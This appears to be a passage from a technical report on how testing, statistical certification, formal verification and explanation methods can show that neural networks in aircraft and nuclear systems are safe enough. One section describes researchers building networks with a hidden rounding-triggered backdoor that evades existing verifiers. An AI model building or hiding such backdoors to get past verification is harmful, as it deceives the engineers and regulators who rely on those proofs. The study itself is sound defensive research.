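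The bigger problem for Cummings's explanation is that networks also fail where uncertainty is low. The accident model of Jeong and colleagues failed on about 4 per cent of cases that closely resembled its training data. Even if an engineer had followed her advice and used the detector of Dario and colleagues only in clear daylight and on a normal approach path, it would still have been wrong on one image in five.

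## How much testing would show that a network is safe enough?

Testers can discover within minutes that a runway detector is wrong on one picture in five. Showing that a detector almost never fails takes far longer, because testers must keep going until they would probably have seen a failure if the true failure rate were too high.

A network with frozen weights always returns the same output for the same picture, so the only element of chance is which pictures it receives. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that if a program fails on an input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when the input will next occur. Engineers can therefore give software a failure rate, but only for a particular setting.

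### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that a component fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, engineers calculate the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

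A higher failure rate would make n trials without a failure even less likely, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper bound. The 99 per cent bound is 4.6/n. If the component fails once during the n trials, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Aviation allows a catastrophic failure condition at most once in a billion flight hours, so testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a network meets this limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. For a reactor protection system that is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 demands without a failure.

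Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They describe an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the observer can be 95 per cent sure of only about the next 53.

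The aviation limit of one failure per billion hours is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one failure of a given critical system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Why reactor protection is easier to test than flight control

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure, and that running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

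Testing takes much less time for a system that rarely has to act, if testers can feed it inputs faster than it would receive them in service. The table assumes that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system gets an input in service | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.1 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
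| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight control computer that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Butler and Finelli warn that the lower rows are optimistic, because slow systems usually need more time per input and somebody has to check every answer. But a reactor protection system may face only one real demand in ten years, and a test rig that can imitate a demand in one minute can run 30,000 of them in three weeks.

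The 1993 papers also examined two ways to avoid such long testing. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose estimated time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimate less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, and those that remain can be very rare. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

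The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a case where they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

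Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the lowest software failure rate anyone can validate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Readers have often cited them for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they said they had never set one. They also disagreed with practitioners who used their argument to defend certification based on good development practice alone, because they thought choosing between two sets of practices still requires some estimate of how often the resulting systems would cause accidents.

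### Statistical testing at Sizewell B and after

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary one that does not use computers. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the plant's operator had made an acceptable safety case.

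According to Littlewood, the primary system was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, testers need about 3,000 failure-free demands to support that claim. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a plan to test a representative set of the equipment in late 1992, as part of the safety demonstration. Littlewood adds that engineers did extensive statistical testing of the software's reliability after licensing, so the licence must have rested on other evidence.

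Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article gives a much stricter figure of 1 failure in 10 million demands for Sizewell B's protection system. This figure probably covers the primary and secondary systems together. Testing the pair directly to that level would take 30 million demands, so the claim depends on how rarely both fail at once.

British nuclear plants now use statistical testing. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how the power company EDF Energy does it. Engineers model the situations a device will encounter in service, draw random tests from that model, and arrange them so that earlier tests do not influence later ones. They also need an oracle, a trustworthy way to decide whether each output was right. For one valve controller, they compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and that of the old controller it was replacing.

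Another device had to raise an alarm when a strain reading changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. EDF ran over 3,000 tests of about a minute each, or roughly 50 hours of testing, and included faults such as broken wires in about a tenth of them. The device missed some changes that were only just large enough to require an alarm. An undocumented feature was rounding one of its time settings down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the setting and ran a new set of tests, which produced no failures.

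### What makes a network harder to test

The strain detector has one main input, and engineers can describe how strain changes. The 3/n rule is much easier to misuse with a camera picture, which has millions of brightness values.

Successive pictures are not independent trials, because a low sun can spoil every picture in an approach. The runway camera works from five kilometres down to 300 metres. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft covers that distance in about 67 seconds, and the camera takes about 670 pictures. Suppose testers fly 3,000 approaches without a failure and collect 2 million pictures. If they treat the pictures as independent, they will put the failure rate at no more than 1.5 per million pictures and may conclude that three wrong pictures in a row are practically impossible. But the test has shown only that a low sun spoils every picture on fewer than about 1 approach in 1,000,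 and the same limit applies to three wrong pictures in a row.

Testers should therefore count approaches. If an average flight lasts two hours, the aviation limit requires 1.5 billion failure-free approaches. Even approaches are not fully independent if many use the same runway on the same afternoon.

The trials must also resemble real operation. In the earlier example, the network fails on 1 approach in 1,000, always when facing a low sun. If the tests include no low sun, 30,000 approaches may pass without a failure, giving an apparent upper bound of 1 in 10,000 when the true failure rate is ten times higher. Distribution shift can cause the same error if operating conditions change after the test.

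Each retraining also restarts the count of test hours. Littlewood argues that the cautious course, even for ordinary software, is to treat a program as new after every fix, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. A programmer who changes one line can at least give reasons why the rest of the program behaves as before, but such reasons are weaker for retraining, which usually changes weights throughout the network. A report from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, likewise says that confidence-building work, which includes statistical testing, should use the final version of the software. If the maker of the runway network retrains it once a year, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft never logs more than 3 million hours on one version. That supports a claim of one failure in a million hours, which is a thousand times the permitted rate.

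### Simulation

Simulation can supply the missing approaches. At 67 seconds each, 1.5 billion approaches would take about 3,200 years in real time, but 10,000 computers each running ten times faster than real time would finish in about 12 days. The runway's exact position in each simulated image is also known, so the simulator provides the oracle. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a related idea, in which engineers run nuclear software on simulated hardware to carry out huge numbers of tests at the same time.

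Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but add that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. For a camera, the simulator's pictures must cause failures about as often as real ones would, and its weather, lighting and runways must occur in realistic proportions. The first condition is hard to assume, because a detector trained on one flight simulator's pictures did poorly on those from four other tools.

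Suppose a condition occurs on one real approach in a million, the network always fails in it, and the simulator cannot produce it. The network then fails about 500 times more often than the aviation limit allows, and no number of simulated approaches will reveal these failures. The 3/n rule still applies to conditions missing from the simulator, so engineers would have to examine about 3 million real approaches without finding such a condition to show that they occur on fewer than one approach in a million.

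### Searching for rare failures

Testers can save effort by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this in the calculation. Suppose that 1 approach in 10,000 has a low sun over wet pavement. To show that this condition adds less than one failure per billion approaches to the total, testers must show that the failure rate within the condition is below 1 in 100,000. That takes 300,000 runs without a failure, compared with 3 billion if they sampled all approaches equally. The method assumes that testers know how common the condition is. It also doesn't cover the other 9,999 approaches, which need their own evidence.

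A second method works without testers having to name the dangerous condition in advance. They run 1,000 simulated approaches, measure how far the predicted corners are from the true ones, and keep the worst tenth. They then create realistic variations of those approaches until they have 1,000 again, keep the worst tenth, and repeat. After nine rounds and only about 9,000 runs, they reach errors that occur about once in a billion approaches (0.1⁹).

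A staged search works only if large errors develop out of moderate ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, unlike the failure of a beam under a growing load. Vision networks can fail in both ways. The runway detector tested in artificial fog made more errors as the fog thickened, and a staged search could probably follow that trend. But the search could easily miss an image in which a tiny change flips the network's answer, because there may be no near misses leading up to it.

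### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually have some opinion of a component before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that opinion with the test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the prior belief counts as b hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the odds are even that the program will run for another b + t₀ hours without one. If an airline wants even odds of a million failure-free hours and can test for only 1,000, b has to be 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief, which someone has to justify.

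A developer's record is one possible justification, but a weak one. If a method has succeeded on all n projects so far, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the estimated chance of success on the next project is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successful networks, that is 11 in 12, so the next one has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and in 1993 nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

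Good development practice may help more with short, conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such practice is evidence that a program has no faults, in which case it would never fail, however long it ran. Few engineers would claim that a vision network has no faults, since it is an approximation from the start. Strigini (2025) notes that writing out a probabilistic argument formally can turn an outlandish claim into a supportable one, usually by making it more modest and showing what evidence is still needed.

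### A statistical certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage certification scheme. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the network must tolerate. The developer then uses statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to check whether the network meets the limit. These tools need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they can work on networks of any size.

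RoMA makes many randomly changed copies of one picture, keeping the changes within the permitted range. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and if they don't, whether they do after a mathematical transformation. It uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random set of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

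The bell curve lets a small sample support a claim about very rare events. Suppose that 1,000 changed pictures give wrong-answer confidences that average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 is six standard deviations above the average, and a value drawn from a bell curve exceeds that about once in a billion times. But none of the 1,000 values came near 0.5. If 1 change in 100,000 triggers a different kind of failure, the sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could certify an unsafe network if it missed a narrow region of failures.

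In a comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is good evidence for the method when failures are fairly common, but an error of up to 1 per cent is far too large to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

The margin for sampling error creates a second difficulty. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and say developers can use it to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the calculation gives ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Counting failure-free trials would take 4.6 billion pictures. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative.

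The scheme also starts only from pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how often small changes make a right answer wrong. It leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong to begin with, which were a fifth of the total for the runway detector tested on new runways. The certificate does not cover unfamiliar inputs, and developers must repeat the test after every significant update. Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system for cars, but they report no measured failure rate and leave validation on a real deployed system to future work.

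Their first stage does not depend on these statistics. A regulator could publish the acceptable failure rate and the operating conditions before testing begins, then require the developer to count failure-free approaches.

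## Can a network be mathematically proved safe?

Engineers cannot test every possible input to a network. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the problem. An engineer writes one condition on the inputs and another on the outputs, and a program called a verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition but breaks the second. For a collision-avoidance network, the input condition might be that another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the output condition might be that the network does not output "clear of conflict".

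If the verifier finds such an input, engineers can run it through the network to confirm the problem. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before determining whether the property holds.

### A proof about two units

Most of the networks that researchers verify use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

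A simple example is a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Neither unit can exceed 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows for both units reaching 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

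The engineer can instead split the problem by the sign of x:

- If x is zero or more, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Therefore y never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

Here one split is enough for both units, because both depend on the sign of x. In a larger network, each unit may need its own split, and every split doubles the number of cases. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 units can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check. But many splits are unnecessary. If x only ranged from 0.5 to 1, for example, the first unit would always pass its input and the second would always give zero. Practical verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only the units that the bounds leave undecided.

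### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes, far less than the table they replace. There is one network for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes the other five measurements as inputs. In these networks, the best instruction is the one with the lowest score.

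Earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent with each other. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after fixing it five times. After it split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

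The team checked ten properties:

| Situation and required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores no more than 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
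| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone follows: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
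| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The networks violated the two properties for different reasons. The team judged the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away. The fault there was in the property, not the networks. For property 8, the verifier found an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

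The proofs were slow, with Property 1 alone taking about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The team also tested how far each of five inputs to one network could change without altering the instruction. For one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any of its values would alter the instruction, but found a change within 0.05 that did.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. They showed how to turn a known hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to set switches to 1 (on) or 0 (off) so that every rule on a list holds. A typical rule requires at least one of the switches a, b and c to be on. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if all three switches are off. The network adds up these results, so its output can reach the number of rules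 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, and nobody knows a method that can. This is a worst-case result, so verifiers could still be fast on many practical networks.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems. The field is growing, since only eight teams took part a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

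The best tools replace the corner in each ReLU with straight-line limits. In the two-unit example, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without any split. In bigger networks the lines leave slack. At x = 0, the upper limit is 0.5 but the unit's output is 0. The tools split units when this slack is too large, and run many of the resulting cases in parallel on graphics processors.

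The table shows the best result on four sets of problems.

| Network's task | Adjustable numbers per network | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu instructions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
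| Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, although some of the original proofs had taken days. The second row comes from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The properties in that row include robustness to sensor errors, and rules that the estimated life must be within a certain range when the readings are within a given range.

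Levy and Perl argue that exact proof becomes unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. This is too pessimistic about network size alone, because the best tool settled 160 of the 200 problems about the photograph classifiers, which are far larger, within 100 seconds each. But the size of the input region also matters. An ACAS Xu property can cover thousands of metres of airspace, whereas each photograph problem covers only tiny changes to one picture.

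A verifier is also software and can be wrong. The competition recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Engineers can check a claimed violation by running the input through the network, but a claim that no violation exists is much harder to check, so the organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs. Independent checking would matter even more for tools like the second-placed one, which had no recorded errors but which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant.

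### Nobody can write "contains a runway" as a formula

Each input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity such as a distance or a speed, so an engineer can write "intruder straight ahead" as limits on a few numbers. When the input is a camera image, the numbers are pixel brightness values, and no known formula over them separates pictures that contain a runway from pictures that don't, which is why engineers train networks to find runways.

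The engineer also cannot write down which pictures the camera might realistically take. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. Even describing them by weather and position is difficult, because some conditions depend on one another in ways that are almost impossible to define beforehand (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*).

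The usual substitute is local robustness. An engineer takes a picture with a known label and proves that the network's answer stays the same, or nearly the same, when every brightness value changes by no more than a small amount. The proof rules out the tiny adversarial changes described earlier, but only around that picture. Suppose the proof allows each value to change by 2/255 of its range, or 0.8 per cent. If the aircraft moves slightly sideways and a white runway marking shifts by one pixel, some values change by more than half their range, so the proof doesn't cover the new picture even though it shows the same runway.

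Researchers also still cannot prove robustness for many ordinary pictures. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network was right on 83.5 per cent of small photographs in ten classes, but its answer was both right and provably stable, for changes of up to 2/255, on only 66.0 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57.2 per cent and provably stable on 35.5 per cent.

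Researchers have started to use camera movements instead of brightness changes. One set of problems in the competition uses indoor scenes with movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. That rotation would be an eightieth of a pixel in the runway camera, where each pixel covers 0.02 degrees.

Engineers can also put an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the network they want to verify. Researchers did this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the error in its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. It produces a matching image, which the steering network takes as input. A verifier can treat the pair as one network with four inputs, so engineers can write properties such as "if the aircraft is left of the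 centreline, steer right".

But the proof then covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator never draws snow or a low sun, the proof leaves out those conditions, as would tests in a simulator that lacked them. Even for pictures the generator can draw, a property may not hold. In a similar set of problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved 8 of 21 properties, found violations of 12, and left one unsettled.

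An engineer can also write the property incorrectly. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that one line of mathematics describing a robustness property can become a couple of thousand lines in the standard format of the time, and that the engineer had to write the opposite of the desired property because verifiers search for violations. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of the format with a formal grammar, which should catch some of these mistakes but won't detect a value entered in metres where the network expects feet.

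### The network in the aircraft may differ from the one in the proof

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. The computer gets the correct answer, 1, if it uses the 64-bit format or subtracts before it adds. A network adds up thousands of products, so its output can depend on the number format and the order of addition. Some processors do many additions at once, and the order may change from one run to the next.

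In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that existing verifiers prove properties of a network that runs with perfect arithmetic. They built networks with a hidden part that reacts to rounding. These networks behave normally with perfect arithmetic, but by design they give wrong answers on a computer that uses a particular number format or order of addition. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

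An attacker has to design such a network, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The attack matters most when an aircraft maker buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. Rounding normally changes the output of an honestly trained network only slightly, but that can still break a property that holds by a very small margin. The competition's organisers faced this problem when they checked claimed violations. If an input broke a property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001 in the output, they did not count it as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof.

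Engineers can deal with rounding by proving a stricter property than they need. If y must stay below 1.5 and they can show that rounding never changes it by more than 0.01, a proof that y stays below 1.49 is enough. They can also fix the number format and the order of addition on the aircraft's computer, and calculate the bounds for that arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

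Translating a network into another format can introduce differences, as rounding can. Verifiers usually read a copy of the network in a standard exchange format. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the format's documentation describes one of the most common operations in image networks in a single sentence, with no mathematical definition. The proof therefore also depends on the translation being correct.

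### From one output to a whole flight

A proof about one output may show little about whether two aircraft will collide. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu study is that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead (about 460 to 550 metres), the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. If they are at the same height and flying straight at each other, they will meet in less than a second. The strongest instruction, a turn of 3 degrees per second, would move the drone sideways by only about 7 metres in that time. "Clear of conflict" would be the wrong output, but whether the drone avoids a collision depends on the instructions it received earlier. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the instructions avoids collisions.

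A proof of safety has to include the loop between the network and the aircraft, because the network's output changes the aircraft's movement, which changes the next input. In closed-loop verification, engineers add equations for the aircraft's movement. The verifier starts with a range of possible positions and speeds, calculates every output the network could give, and uses the equations to find every position and speed that could follow. It repeats this for each time step and checks that none of the results is dangerous. The calculated ranges are usually a little too wide, and the excess can grow with every step until the result is useless for a long flight.

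Engineers can avoid this growth by finding a set of safe states that the aircraft can never leave. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A verifier proves that, whenever the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centreline, the steering removes at least 30 per cent of the offset each second without overshooting. Wind can push the aircraft sideways by up to 2 metres each second. From the worst starting point, 10 metres out, the aircraft ends the second at most 7 + 2 = 9 metres out. It is still within 10 metres, so the same proof applies to every later second, however long the aircraft taxis.

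The competition's problems on certifying controllers use this kind of argument. Each certificate is a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that no marked state breaks the safety rules and that a marked state always leads to another marked state. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving 6 certificates correct and finding faults in the other 6. These systems are small, with only two to six numbers describing each state.

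The result also depends on the equations of motion. If the wind in the taxiway example can push the aircraft by 4 metres in a second instead of 2, the worst case becomes 11 metres and the proof fails. Another set of problems in the competition, about keeping a small drone stable, replaces the real equations with a neural network that approximates the drone's motion. A proof for that model would apply to a real drone only if engineers could establish a limit on the difference between the two, which would require flight measurements.

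## Can explanations or human operators catch a network's errors?

Formal proof works best when engineers can state a property as limits on a few numbers. They cannot define "an image that contains a runway" this way, but a person can recognise one at a glance. Engineers therefore also rely on people to judge whether a network has good reasons for its answers, or to catch its wrong answers while it is operating.

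The time available for studying an explanation depends on who needs it. An engineer can spend months looking for faults in a network before approval, but a pilot has only seconds to decide whether to trust one output. An accident investigator also has months, but wants to understand a single event. If the aircraft recorded the images the network received, the investigator can run them through the same network with its weights unchanged and see which changes to an image correct the output.

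### How LIME explains one answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely known explanation method called LIME. It needs only a network's inputs and outputs. To explain one picture, a program takes these steps:

1. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
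3. It runs every copy through the network and records the score.
4. It fits a simple formula that estimates the score by adding up one number for each visible patch. The formula may use only a few patches, so that a person can read it.

The program chooses the formula that minimises the sum of π × (f − g)² over all the copies, where f is the network's score for a copy, g is the formula's estimate of that score, and π is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The formula therefore describes how the network behaves near one picture, and another picture may need a different formula.

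The runway finder in an earlier example gives a strip of ground 1 point for straight edges and 3 for a row of lights. A strip scores 4 when both are visible, 3 with only the lights, 1 with only the edges, and 0 with neither. The explanation "3 for the lights plus 1 for the edges" fits all four scores exactly, and an engineer can see from it that the network relies mainly on the lights.

Suppose instead that the network gives 4 points if it finds either the lights or the edges. The scores are then 4, 4, 4 and 0, and no formula of this kind can match them. If all four copies count equally, the best fit is 1 point plus 2 for the lights and 2 for the edges, which is wrong by 1 point every time. It also implies that hiding the lights would lower the score by 2 points, when the score would stay at 4. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that a simple formula may not fit, and suggest measuring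 how well it fits and showing the user the result. A picture with grey patches is also unlike the training pictures, so the network may respond to it in ways it never would in flight.

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one answer from a large image network. The aircraft's approach with the runway camera lasts 67 seconds. Even if LIME were now a hundred times faster, the camera would take 60 more pictures before the pilot got an explanation of the first. LIME is therefore more useful before the network is approved or after an accident.

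### The wolf and the husky

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom.

In a test of the explanation method LIME, 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning saw ten of an image classifier's answers. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME's explanations.

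| | Before explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, although no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them. The students saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have made them distrust a good one.

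A larger test of that second point used two programs that sorted messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned from clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. It scored 94.0 per cent on test messages from the same collection but 57.3 per cent on new websites. The researchers trained the other program after removing many such clues, and it scored 88.6 per cent on the test messages and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Anyone who compared only the scores on the test messages would have chosen the program that did worse on the websites. Most people who saw explanations for a few messages chose the better program, although they were not experts in machine learning.

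Snow and the word "Posting" are clues that are easy to name. A runway detector trained on pictures from one simulator may depend on a subtler clue, such as how that simulator draws asphalt. LIME would then highlight the runway itself, and the engineer would see nothing wrong. Engineers can also miss a bad clue because they check too few explanations. If the network relies on that clue in 1 picture in 1,000, an engineer who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it.

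### Convincing explanations of the wrong thing

People can find an explanation sensible even if it does not describe the model. To test whether explanations were accurate, Ribeiro and colleagues used simple models that judged each review from at most ten words, so they knew which words mattered. Their method, LIME, recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. An older method that approximated the whole model at once recovered far fewer. Both methods produce a short list of words, and a reader could not tell from the list alone which was more accurate.

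Engineers can test a method for explaining an image network's outputs by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and running the method again. A runway-detection network can no longer find runways after this change. If the method still highlights the runway's edges, it is responding to edges in the picture and reveals little about the trained network.

Other researchers try to interpret the network's internal signals directly. If an engineer found a group of units that responded to rows of lights, they could switch those units off and see whether the network still found the runway. If it didn't, that would be stronger evidence that the network relied on the lights than a highlighted patch would be. But the test would only check for a dependence the engineer had thought to look for.

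### Should engineers use only models that people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. A readable model for diagnosing reactor faults could be a short list of rules, such as "if pressure is falling and humidity in the containment building is rising, report a leak". A reviewer can question each rule and trace it to a requirement. An explanation added afterwards is a second model, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it can rarely be completely faithful to the original model unless it describes that model in full.

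They reply that readable models do not suit every task. A model with five to ten inputs may work for a medical risk score but not for text. It would work even less well for images from the runway camera, since no single pixel means anything. Engineers can still limit the opaque part. In the runway example, only the step that finds the corners is a network, so reviewers can read everything after it. Rudin's advice is easier to follow for plant readings, such as pressures and temperatures. Among the many models that fit the data equally well, one may be simple enough to read.

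Others object that demonstrated reliability matters more than understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials show that the benefits outweigh the harm. This argument is good when failures are common enough to count. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a fatal reaction, then by the 3/n rule such reactions affect fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000, which may be acceptable for a serious illness. Staff at a nuclear plant could test a document search tool the same way, by checking how often it misses a relevant page.

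Even for conventional software, nobody has the 3 billion failure-free flight hours that this argument would require for a catastrophic failure condition. Regulators instead rely on tracing and review, which both depend on people being able to read the code. Opacity therefore matters most where failures are too rare to measure their rate. But a readable model can still be wrong, because one of its rules may contain the wrong number.

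### Automation bias

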